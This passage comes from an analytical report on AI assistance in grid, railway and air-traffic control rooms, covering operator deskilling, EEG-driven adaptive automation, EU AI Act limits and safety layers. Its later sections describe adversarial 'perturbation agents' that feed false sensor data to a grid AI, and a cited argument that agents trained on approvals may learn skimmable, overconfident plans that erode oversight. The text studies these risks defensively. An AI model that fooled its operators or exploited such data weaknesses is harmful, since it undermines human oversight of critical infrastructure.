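An operator who has watched an AI for hours may be slow to take over because they have lost track of the situation. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide for aviation, calls this "out-of-the-loop" problem well documented. The problem passes once the operator has caught up, but loss of skill lasts longer. Someone who has not planned a switching sequence for a year may know exactly what is happening on the grid but not know what to do.

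The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from other fields. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share of examinations in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

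Grid operators have reason to take the pilots' result seriously, because finding a remedy for an overload is almost entirely mental work. But pilots and doctors differ from grid operators in their training and how often they practise, and there seem to be no comparable measurements from grid, railway or air traffic control rooms.

New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who supervise automation after years of manual work are "riding on their skills", which later generations will not have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the warning to cybersecurity, where newcomers may learn to run powerful AI agents without knowing enough to work out why one has failed.

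Picault and Goubet point out that expert grid operators have little time to mentor newcomers, and that AI agents could let trainees explore the grid's behaviour without first mastering every simulation tool. This is an advantage as long as trainees learn to use the tools themselves before they have to work without the agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans and results faster than a person can review them, and people who must approve one step after another stop looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they get worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken scrutiny further.

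Much of their evidence concerns chatbots and coding tools, and they present the training loop as a possibility. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan already under way. This argument is good for AI that acts in real time but weaker for a tool like GridOptions, whose users compare finished plans the evening before.

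They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because evaluating an explanation also requires the abilities that people are losing. If so, employers have to maintain those abilities directly.

### What keeps skills alive, and what it costs

*Up-skilling human expertise with AI* (Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler) compares expertise to a muscle that weakens without exercise. The simplest way for operators to exercise it is to handle some cases without the AI. If an operator deals with 200 overloads a year and handles one in ten manually, at ten extra minutes each, the practice adds a little over three hours of work a year.

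The greater drawback of having operators practise without the AI is that some of their decisions will be worse if the AI is the better planner. Limiting practice to quiet days would reduce this risk but would not prepare operators for difficult conditions such as storms. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator work alone and have the AI interrupt only if a simulation shows that the operator's plan would break a limit.

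Simulator drills can give operators practice with wrong recommendations from the AI. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an operator who receives 200 a year will see about two wrong ones. A drill with ten wrong recommendations gives operators about as many as they would see in five years of normal work. But drills take staff off the roster, and someone has to keep the scenarios realistic. A drill in which the AI is always wrong would also teach operators to distrust it, so most of its recommendations should be correct.

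Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output during normal work as well, to check whether people notice. On a grid, this would be acceptable only if the software reliably blocked the planted action. Even then, operators might resent the trick and start doubting good advice.

Asking operators for their own plan before they see the AI's gives the AI better training data and keeps the operators in practice. An operator who first writes "switch at substation 5, line 7 should drop to 85%" is less likely to accept the AI's answer too readily and can compare the prediction with the result. But writing a plan takes time, which rules it out when the operator has only two minutes to act, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Asking for plans in only a sample of unhurried cases would keep much of the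 benefit.

Outcome feedback would address the gap that Berger and colleagues found. The simulator replays described earlier can supply this feedback if they also include a run with no action, which shows whether the remedy was necessary. The replays take computing power and analysts' time.

A single outcome can also mislead operators about the AI's accuracy. If the AI estimates a 10% risk of an overload and the overload happens, the estimate may still have been right. Operators learn more from a summary of 50 cases with that same estimate. If the estimates are accurate, about five of those cases will have led to an overload.

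No long-term trial in a control room seems to have compared these measures. Drills and outcome feedback seem the best measures to start with, because neither slows a live decision.

### Measuring learning and decay

A company that measures only how well operators perform with the AI will not notice that they are losing skill. To detect the loss, it has to test them periodically in a simulator with the AI switched off and compare the results with those from before it introduced the AI. In a hypothetical example, a company introduces the AI in one control room first so that it can use a second one for comparison.

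| Good decisions in test scenarios | Before the AI | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| First control room, AI on | – | 94% |
| First control room, AI off | 80% | 70% |
| Second control room, which has no AI yet | 80% | 76% |

The first control room appears to perform better than ever with the AI on, but its operators' scores have dropped by 10 points with it off. Scores in the second control room have dropped by 4 points, perhaps because the new scenarios were harder, so the AI probably accounts for about 6 points of the first room's decline.

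SafeTeam recommends varying the order of the conditions in such a test to control for learning and fatigue. If every operator did the test without AI at the end of a long session, tiredness would look like lost skill.

The four mental models need separate tests, because an operator may understand the grid well and the AI badly. Operators could predict the flow on line 7 after a switching action, identify the scenarios in which the AI will fail, and name the colleagues a remedy would affect. To test their model of themselves, they could estimate how often they choose redispatch and check the estimate against the log. Repeating the tests some weeks later would show whether they had retained what they learned.

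Operating logs provide continuous evidence, but it is more ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which raises the same concern as mirroring. Reviews can get faster through either over-reliance or experience, and the test without the AI can distinguish the two. If an operator's reviews get faster while their results without the AI hold steady, the operator has probably become more skilled, but if those results fall, the operator needs more practice.

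## Measuring the operator's mental state and adapting to it

Tests and logs show how an operator's skills change over months, but workload, stress and fatigue can change within minutes. Some researchers want the AI to detect these faster changes and adjust its help, which is augmented cognition in the narrower sense.

The term spread through a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the early 2000s. The Navy scientist Dylan Schmorrow was instrumental in building up the field there. The idea of linking automation to brain activity is slightly older. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, describe laboratory experiments from 1999 and 2000 that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The experiments showed that an EEG signal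 could switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. People's workload fell when the automation took over, which is unsurprising because it removed part of the work.

Engineers call automation "adaptive" if the system changes how much it does, and "adaptable" if the person makes the change. The aim is to keep workload in a middle range, because people perform worse when they have too much or too little to do.

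### From a signal to a change in the work

Suppose a grid operator is dealing with the overload on line 7 when alarms arrive from two other areas. An adaptive assistant would go through five steps:

1. Sensors record signals such as brain activity or eye movements, and software counts the operator's open tasks.
2. A model converts these into an estimate of workload, stress or fatigue.
3. A rule decides whether the estimate, or a forecast of it, justifies a change.
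4. The assistant changes the display, for example by hiding minor alarms, or takes over some routine tasks.
5. The assistant measures again and keeps, increases or withdraws the help.

An error in the second step can cause harm in the fourth. If the assistant wrongly estimates that the operator is overloaded and hides an alarm, the operator loses information without any benefit. The same estimate could also set the alarm attention budget described earlier.

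| Signal | What it measures | Typical delay | Burden on the operator | What limits its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Brain activity that changes with mental effort | About 30 seconds of averaging | Electrodes on the scalp, often with gel | Movement, speech and blinks disturb the signal |
| Eye tracking | Gaze, blinks and pupil size | Seconds to a minute | Cameras or special glasses | Pupils also react to light, and operators look at many screens |
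| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | One to five minutes | Chest strap or watch | Movement, caffeine and illness also affect it |
| Speech | Pitch, pace and pauses | Until the operator next speaks | None if a microphone is already in use | Voices differ, and grid operators may say little |
| Task load | Number of aircraft, trains, alarms or open tasks | Almost none, and software can forecast it | None | It ignores the person's condition |

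The table is a general guide and is not based on a direct comparison of the measures. Task load is the cheapest to measure and the easiest to forecast, using flight plans or timetables. But it is the same for a rested operator and one at the end of a night shift, which is the main reason to measure the operator as well.

### The 2016 experiment with trainee controllers

Aricò and colleagues used a realistic air traffic simulator to test a system that measures the operator's mental state and adapts to it. The participants were 12 students, aged about 23, finishing three years of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Each wore nine electrodes.

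The researchers first recorded each student's brain waves during three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. They used these recordings to build a personal workload index from theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to get stronger as a task gets harder, and alpha waves further back, which tend to get weaker. On average, the index correctly distinguished easy from hard traffic 75% of the time in these recordings. During the experiment, the software averaged the index over 30 seconds and switched on the help whenever the average passed the student's threshold.

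The software helped the students by changing the radar screen, without taking over any of their tasks. It hid non-critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more noticeable and removed aircraft that would not enter the sector.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The help came on more often in hard traffic. In hard traffic, the EEG index was lower and reaction times were shorter with the help than without it. These differences were only just statistically significant (p-values between 0.04 and 0.045). The students also rated their workload lower with the help, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

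The experiment is good evidence that the loop can run in a realistic setting, but not that measuring brain activity was necessary. The researchers did not test a version in which the display changes stayed on throughout, or one in which they came on when the number of aircraft passed a limit, and either might have worked just as well. The brain signals may also have changed only because the students were looking at a different screen.

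A follow-up, *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019), addressed the opposite danger, that controllers lose track of the traffic when automation does most of the work.

### From display changes to sharing flights

The CODA project ran from September 2023 to February 2026. Its assistant forecasts traffic and the controller's tasks and mental state, and proposes flights that an AI could handle. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that funded the project, such an assistant might also switch on other AI tools or request that a sector be split.

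In the final test, four controllers spent a week in March 2025 in a simulator in Madrid (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and had two sudden peaks in a third. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each transfer of a flight to the AI. At the higher level, the system transferred flights by itself and the controller could take them back.

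The controllers were more vigilant, less stressed and less tired, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak times. The controllers' mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the effort of learning the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was handling, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. CODA's announcement nevertheless lists workload among the improvements, perhaps because it also covers earlier trials.

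Bonelli reports that EEG reliably measured all the mental states during the test, but that forecasting them was harder. Forecasts of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, while those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

Four people are too few to establish a benefit. As with the 2016 experiment, Bonelli reports no comparison with an assistant that reacts to traffic alone, so the sensors' contribution is unknown. BrainSigns, an Italian company that measures brain activity, took part in the 2016 experiment, its follow-up and CODA, so these results do not come from independent groups.

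Work on electricity grids and railways is less advanced. INESC TEC, which leads AI4REALNET, is developing a Human Assessment Model that estimates stress and cognitive performance in real time from physiological signals. The model's recent applications focus on railway workers and grid management. A German project described by Fraunhofer plans two control-room simulators for assessing grid staff under different levels of stress. Researchers have taken physiological measurements from Australian energy market operators during training and normal work. These projects concern the first two steps of the loop, so a grid company would still have to find out which changes help its operators.

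### Preventing constant switching

An assistant that switches its help on and off too often adds to the operator's workload, because the operator has to keep checking which alarms are hidden and who is handling which task. If a single threshold determines when the assistant helps, this happens whenever the estimate of the operator's mental state hovers around that threshold.

One safeguard is to use two thresholds, a high one for switching the help on and a lower one for switching it off. While the estimate is between them, the help stays on or off as it was. Another safeguard is a minimum dwell time, here meaning that the estimate must stay beyond a threshold for a certain time before the system switches the help on or off.

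The following invented trace shows a workload index from 0 to 100, measured once a minute. The single threshold is 60. The paired thresholds are 70 for switching on and 50 for switching off, and the dwell rule requires two readings in a row.

| Minute | Index | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | off | off | off |
| 2 | 62 | **on** | off | off |
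| 3 | 57 | **off** | off | off |
| 4 | 72 | **on** | **on** | off |
| 5 | 49 | **off** | **off** | off |
| 6 | 61 | **on** | off | off |
| 7 | 71 | on | **on** | off |
| 8 | 74 | on | on | **on** |
| 9 | 58 | **off** | on | on |
| 10 | 61 | **on** | on | on |
| 11 | 48 | **off** | **off** | on |
| 12 | 47 | off | off | **off** |
| Switches | | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The reading of 72 in minute 4 could come from a head movement that disturbed the sensor. Two thresholds alone would react to it, but the dwell rule does not. However, the dwell rule also delays help for the real rise in workload from minute 6 or 7 to minute 8.

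The gap between the thresholds also has to be wider than the drop in the index that the help causes. Suppose the index is 64 without help and 56 with it. With a single threshold of 60, the help would switch on, the index would fall, the help would switch off, and the index would rise and start the cycle again. With thresholds of 70 and 50, the help would switch on if the index rose to 72, and stay on when the index fell to 64. But if the help lowered the index by 25 points, the index would fall to 47 and the help would switch off, so the cycle would continue.

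Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, build both safeguards into CODA's design. The assistant has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it proposes to take over routine tasks, and in the third, it takes them over unless the controller objects. It never takes over the job of keeping aircraft apart.

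The design grades traffic, task load and the controller's need for support from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and in the near future. Each score is a weighted average:

score = weight × present level + (1 − weight) × predicted level

With equal weights, traffic that is at level 2 now and will soon reach level 3 scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or too uncertain, the system relies on traffic and task load and cannot enter the third mode.

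Using the highest score means that a tired controller on a quiet night would get a high score from fatigue alone, and the assistant might then take over some of the few tasks keeping the controller alert. It would be better to respond to fatigue in quiet traffic with a break or a relief controller, and to add automation only when the controller has too much to do.

The third mode originally gave controllers five seconds to object. Controllers who reviewed the design suggested 10 or 15 seconds, and one called five "much too short". The length of this window matters because the assistant takes the initiative when the controller is busiest and has the least time to check it. The reviewers also wanted about five minutes' warning of mode changes, because that is how far ahead they plan. Only two expert controllers took part in this last review, but their requests are easy to meet.

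### Objections to measuring operators

Sensors that work in the laboratory may not work in a control room. Aricò and colleagues obtained 75% accuracy, while an earlier laboratory result they cite was 95% with about 30 seconds of EEG. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 75% seems to refer to two-second stretches before averaging, but easier laboratory conditions probably explain part of the gap.

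Even 75% accuracy would produce many unnecessary interventions because of the base-rate problem described earlier. If an operator is overloaded for 20 of 200 minutes, a detector that is right 75% of the time flags 15 of those minutes and 45 of the other 180, so the operator is overloaded in only a quarter of the flagged minutes.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026) illustrates two further problems. It reports strong correlations between EEG measures and the performance of professional controllers in a simulator. But technical faults ruined the data of 3 of the 20 participants, and movement and other disturbances spoiled an average of 20% of the recordings, which the researchers replaced with synthetic values. The measures also overlap by design. "Effort" is the strength of frontal theta waves, and "workload" is that same quantity divided by a measure of alpha waves.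 A rise in theta therefore raises both, even if only one mental state has changed.

Supporters can reply that the estimate need not be very accurate if a mistake does little harm. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling on the radio does almost no harm if the controller turns out not to be overloaded. Hiding alarms or taking over flights by mistake can do much more harm, so these actions need a more reliable estimate and the operator's consent. A sensible designer would start with task load and add body sensors only if a trial showed that they improved the timing of the help.

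Privacy is a separate objection, and better sensors make it stronger. Heart data can reveal an illness, and a record of tired or stressful shifts could affect a promotion. An employer can reduce the risk by processing the signals at the workstation, deleting them after the shift and showing the results only to the operator. These limits preserve most of the benefit, because the assistant needs only the current estimate of the operator's state.

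Safety can conflict with this kind of secrecy. In Veyrié and colleagues' workshops, controllers themselves suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue. A supervisor who receives five such alerts about the same person will remember them, even if the software does not store them. The alert could instead report that a sector needs relief, without indicating whether the reason is traffic or the controller's condition. Controllers also preferred a simple fatigue warning to a continuous display of their own mental state, which could distract them.

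### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for electricity, railways and other networks. A system is banned only if it meets all the conditions of the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

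In non-binding guidelines published that February, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which it interprets broadly to include EEG, heartbeats, eye tracking, voice and typing patterns. The ban therefore does not cover workload calculated from the number of aircraft in a sector.

Detecting fatigue also doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act, even when a system infers it from biometric data, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The Commission's example is a system that detects tiredness in a professional pilot or driver and suggests a break to prevent an accident. A system that does the same for a grid operator or an air traffic controller seems equivalent.

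Stress is harder to classify. The Act's list of emotions, which includes anger, shame and excitement, is not exhaustive, and the Commission says the concept should be understood broadly. An assistant that infers stress from heartbeats may therefore need the safety exception. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly and excludes general wellbeing, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. An assistant that estimates stress during heavy traffic to prevent an error has a good case for the exception, but the same model would not if it were run over a year of recordings to find staff close to burnout.

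The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for personal training, provided that the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the person's assessment or promotion. Emotion recognition that is exempt from the ban still counts as high-risk under the Act, so further duties apply. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring fatigue, calculating workload from traffic and not measuring stress. It might lose little, since stress was one of the states that CODA forecast least accurately.

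## Containing wrong decisions

Operators and AI assistants will both make wrong decisions, however well a company divides the work between them. A safety layer is a mechanism that blocks or corrects a dangerous action, whoever proposed it. Railways, grids and air traffic control had safety layers long before AI, but each layer prevents only certain kinds of accident.

### What existing safety systems prevent

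Railway interlocking connects the signals with the points, the movable rails that guide a train onto one track or another. A signal can show "proceed" only if the points have locked, the track ahead is free and no other route conflicts. If a dispatcher or an AI sends two trains onto the same stretch of track, the second one gets a red signal. Interlocking cannot stop a driver who passes that signal, so many railways add equipment that brakes the train automatically. When the signalling fails, staff may have to authorise train movements by voice, with less protection.

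Interlocking also cannot prevent a jam. On a single-track line with one passing loop, a dispatcher might let two eastbound trains fill both tracks of the loop while a westbound train approaches from the other side. The trains then block each other, so every signal correctly stays red and nothing moves until someone reverses a train. Mussi and colleagues note that on a dense network, a local rescheduling decision can affect the entire traffic flow.

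A protection relay on the grid measures current or voltage at one point and opens a breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. This protects the line or generator from damage, but customers may still lose their supply, because the relay opens the breaker regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how such protection can spread an outage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of electrical power that sustains electric and magnetic fields instead of doing work. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), high voltage caused generators to disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and set off a chain reaction. About 2,010 megawatts of generation disconnected within 20 seconds. Automatic systems then cut off consumers, which helps when frequency falls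 but could not correct the excess voltage. It may have raised the voltage further, since lightly loaded lines tend to do so.

According to Power Magazine, Spain's rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left a margin of 5 kilovolts at most, and some plants had set their protection to act even earlier than the rules allowed. Operators had also just damped oscillations on the grid, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range.

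Air traffic control has a conflict alert, which warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. Many aircraft also carry a collision avoidance system that warns the pilots directly and, at its highest level, gives them instructions for manoeuvring. The conflict alert only warns, and the onboard system works only within its design limits.

On 29 January 2025, neither prevented a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the US accident investigators' account. The conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight. They said yes, and he let them keep clear of it by eye. He also told them to pass behind it, but they didn't hear part of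 that instruction because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment.

The airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but it does not give manoeuvring instructions at such low altitude. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that better equipment could have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took 14 to 204 seconds on average to notice various abnormal events. Because collision-avoidance systems leave so little time to respond, designers of an AI assistant should ensure that bad actions are stopped much earlier and treat these systems as a last resort.

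### Checking data and simulating actions

The first added defence is to check the data before the AI uses them. Apart from small losses, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out. If the readings show 100 megawatts entering and 80 leaving, at least one reading is wrong. Grid companies use a program called a state estimator to apply such physical rules to all their measurements at once.

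These checks are easy to run, but someone has to choose a tolerance. One that is too tight makes the program reject good readings during a disturbance, when the AI needs them most, while one that is too loose lets errors through. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) cites earlier work which found that state estimation cannot detect changes of up to 10%. An attacker who alters several readings consistently can also keep the sums in balance.

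The assistant can simulate an action before offering it, as GridOptions and the 2026 competition controller do. Simulating every option takes computing time, and a short simulation misses problems that develop later.

Checking proposals in a simulator also fails when the simulator and the AI use the same wrong model. If both have a breaker at substation 5 as closed when it is open, a switching plan can look harmless in the simulator and cut off a town in reality. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposals are dangerous and the simulator catches 95% of them, so dangerous proposals that get through make up 0.1% of the total. If half of the dangerous proposals come from an error the simulator shares, it misses that half and still catches 95% of the rest. The share that gets through rises to 1.05%, about ten times as many.

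Comparing the simulator's prediction with the measured result after every switching action would expose some errors in the grid model before they matter. This is a better remedy than adding a second simulator, which would not help if it loaded the same model.

### Blocking actions and training under constraints

An action filter removes any action that would break a hard limit. Some limits, such as a minimum pause between uses of a switch, take almost no computing to check, while others require simulating the action's result. The filter can also apply to the operator's own actions, in which case the company has to decide who may override it.

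Filters can also correct an action instead of blocking it. If the AI orders 40 more megawatts from a generator that can add only 25 in the time available, the filter can reduce the order to 25. But relieving an overloaded line may have required all 40, so the corrected action needs its own check.

A strict filter can do harm in an emergency. If line 7 is at 112% of its limit and the best available action brings it down to 103%, a filter that rejects everything above 100% will block that action. When no action meets every limit, the filter should allow the one that reduces the danger most. A filter that looks only one step ahead can also approve several actions that are each acceptable but together leave no safe option, as happened with the trains in the passing loop.

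Constrained training teaches the AI to avoid such actions in the first place. It still aims for the highest total reward but adds a ceiling on total harm:

maximise expected Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), subject to expected Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d

Here t counts the time steps, and r and γ are the reward and the discount factor from the earlier formula for the value of a state. The new symbols are c, the harm done at each step, such as the size of an overload, and d, the most harm the designer will accept. A common training method gives the agent a penalty of λ for each unit of harm and adjusts λ after each round:

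new λ = max(0, old λ + rate × (measured harm − d))

If λ is 2, the rate is 0.1, the ceiling is 5 and the measured harm is 8, the penalty rises to 2.3. When the harm falls below 5, the penalty shrinks again, so the agent gives up no more reward than necessary.

Constrained training can still make agents much worse at running the grid. When Marchesini and colleagues added an overload limit to the training of their cooperating agents, the agents could hardly keep even the small grid running. The ceiling also applies only to the average harm across runs. Ignoring the discount, an agent that causes no harm in 99 runs and 500 units in the hundredth exactly meets a ceiling of 5. Constrained training can make dangerous proposals rarer, but a filter is still needed.

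### Unfamiliar conditions and manual control

All these defences depend on models and data from the past, so the assistant should also detect conditions unlike those in its training. A simple monitor checks whether each reading is within the range found in the training data. It would miss a public holiday with low demand, strong wind and a line out for repair if each of these had occurred in training but never all together. A more sensitive monitor would flag this combination but also many harmless ones, and each alert takes up the operator's time or takes the AI out of use.

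Slow changes are harder to notice. A model can lose accuracy as new power plants, timetables or traffic patterns move conditions away from those in its training data. Engineers call this drift. If they keep updating the monitor with recent data, it may start to treat the new conditions as normal.

When the AI can no longer cope, the operator has to take over early enough to do something useful. The handover therefore has to come well before the last time to decide:

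latest handover = last time to decide − time to understand the situation − time to find and test a remedy

If protective equipment will disconnect line 7 at 9:20 and switching takes four minutes, the decision must be made by 9:16. An operator who needs three minutes to understand the situation and six to find and test a remedy must take over by 9:07. If the AI keeps trying until 9:12, the operator gets only four of the nine minutes they need. However, handing over this early means the AI will abandon some problems it would have solved by itself.

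Manual control can also be too slow. Staff manually connect the shunt reactors on Spain's grid, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 on the day of the blackout and that there was no time to connect the rest.

During a long failure, organisations may also struggle to sustain manual control. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026). The figure is weak evidence about control rooms, but a company that plans to fall back on manual control should rehearse it for longer than one shift.

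### Robustness and resilience

Tjhay and colleagues measure an AI's robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is how well the AI keeps performing during a disturbance, and resilience is how quickly and fully it recovers after its performance drops.

For robustness, they compare runs with and without the disturbance, recording how much reward the AI loses, how often it changes its decision, how long the grid survives and how much reward each action earns. For resilience, they measure how long performance takes to reach its lowest point after the disturbance starts, and how long it then takes to reach the highest point that follows. They also record performance at both points and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed performance curves.

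In this invented example, two assistants normally earn 100 points an hour, and a sensor fault begins at 9:00. Performance changes at a steady rate between the times shown.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest performance, reached at 9:30 | 60 points an hour | 80 points an hour |
| Performance at 10:30 | 90 points an hour | 80 points an hour |
| Points lost by 10:30 | 35 | 25 |
| Share of normal points kept | 77% | 83% |

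Assistant A loses 10 points during the half-hour decline (an average of 20 an hour) and 25 during the hour of recovery. Assistant B loses 5 and then 20. B is more robust over these 90 minutes, but A is more resilient. If both stay at their 10:30 level, their total losses are equal at 11:30, and A does better from then on.

Recovery time alone would misrepresent B. Its performance never rises after the low point, so the formula can give a recovery time of zero, as if B had recovered at once. Any report of recovery time therefore also has to include the performance level after recovery.

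### Agents that disturb the AI on purpose

Tjhay and colleagues used these measures to test a learned agent on a simulated grid with 14 nodes, averaging over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. Three "perturbation agents" altered the data the AI received but left the grid itself unchanged:

- **Random errors** imitated faulty sensors. A reading dropped to zero or changed by a random factor, for half an hour on average.
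- **Small targeted changes** of up to 10%, made at every step, reduced the AI's preference for its best action.
- **A learned attacker** chose when and how to strike. It could set readings to zero or to a very large number, or make small changes that pushed the AI towards a particular action.

| Disturbance | Total reward and survival time, compared with normal | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
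|---|---|---|
| Random errors, at five different rates | Above 90%, except at the highest rate | 6 to 34 |
| Small targeted changes | Above 90% | 2 |
| Learned attacker | Below 30% | 53 |

With random errors, the AI needed more actions to earn the same reward, although the errors appear almost harmless in the second column. On a real grid, unnecessary switching wears out equipment and takes up operators' time.

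A company that tested only with random faults would have badly overestimated this AI. But the danger to a protected system is probably smaller than the learned attacker's result suggests, because an ordinary data check should catch many of the zeros and very large numbers. The experiment does not show how much damage the attacker could have done with small changes alone.

Recovery was slow. In one example with small targeted changes, performance declined for about 190 five-minute steps (almost 16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (more than 9 hours).

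The resilience figures can mislead if read on their own. The learned attacker did by far the most damage, yet it caused the fewest separate drops in performance and the shortest average decline. A likely reason is that the grid often collapsed before a long decline and recovery could take place. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set the values an AI would need to reach before a company could call it safe to use.

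Developers can use such an attacker to train an AI as well as test it. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this approach for grid agents. The training prepares the AI for attacks the attacker has discovered, so a different kind of attack may still work. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET has developed domain-specific perturbation agents that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

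### Security guidance

The main official advice on security is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider whether the task needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

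Several of the agencies' recommendations match the defences above. Companies should monitor for drift, set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. The agencies also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

They prefer designs in which data flow out of the control network to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the breakers. The drawback is that the AI cannot operate the breakers directly either, so an operator has to carry out its advice. This suits AI-assisted human control but conflicts with the other two interaction modes, in which the AI acts by itself.

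In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published stricter advice on AI agents, mainly those built on language models. They want organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that organisations should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. Taken literally, the advice rules out letting a language-model agent switch power lines, which seems right for now. It applies less clearly to a policy trained only to operate a grid.

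More specific advice for infrastructure may follow. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a version of the US standards agency's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, warns in its November 2026 report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers. It argues that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating a central goal.

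### Whether operator approval is a safety layer

Many designs rely on the operator's approval as the final safeguard. Approval can work well when the AI reasons badly from good data, or when the operator knows something the AI does not, such as that a crew is working at substation 5. It adds little when the operator sees the same wrong data as the AI. In the breaker example, the AI, the simulator and the operator's screen would all show the breaker as closed, so even a careful operator would probably approve the plan.

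In the tests by Tjhay and colleagues, only the AI received false data, and no operator took part. An operator whose screen showed the original readings might have noticed that the AI's description did not match the grid. If an attacker instead made small changes to the readings before they reached the state estimator, the operator and the AI would see the same false data.

A separate source of information helps, but it can also be wrong. The controller in Washington asked the helicopter crew, who could look out of the window, but five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark and the crew may have been looking at a different one. Homendy adds that pilots had kept clear of other aircraft by eye so often that controllers came to expect it, which made a deviation harder to notice. An operator who has approved hundreds of good recommendations can similarly come to expect them, which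 makes a bad one harder to notice.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as separate voltage readings. A grid operator could also call the substation to confirm whether a breaker is open or closed. The call might take several minutes, so it makes most sense before unusual actions that are hard to reverse.

A safety assessment should count operator approval as a layer of protection only against errors that the operator can detect with the information and time available. For errors in data that the operator and the AI both rely on, the assessment should assume that the operator will approve the action, and require either an independent measurement to catch the error or a physical safeguard to limit the harm.

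## Meeting legal and regulatory requirements

EU law also relies on human oversight, but mainly for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The AI Act lists particular uses that fall into this class in Annex III, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. Annex I lists product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

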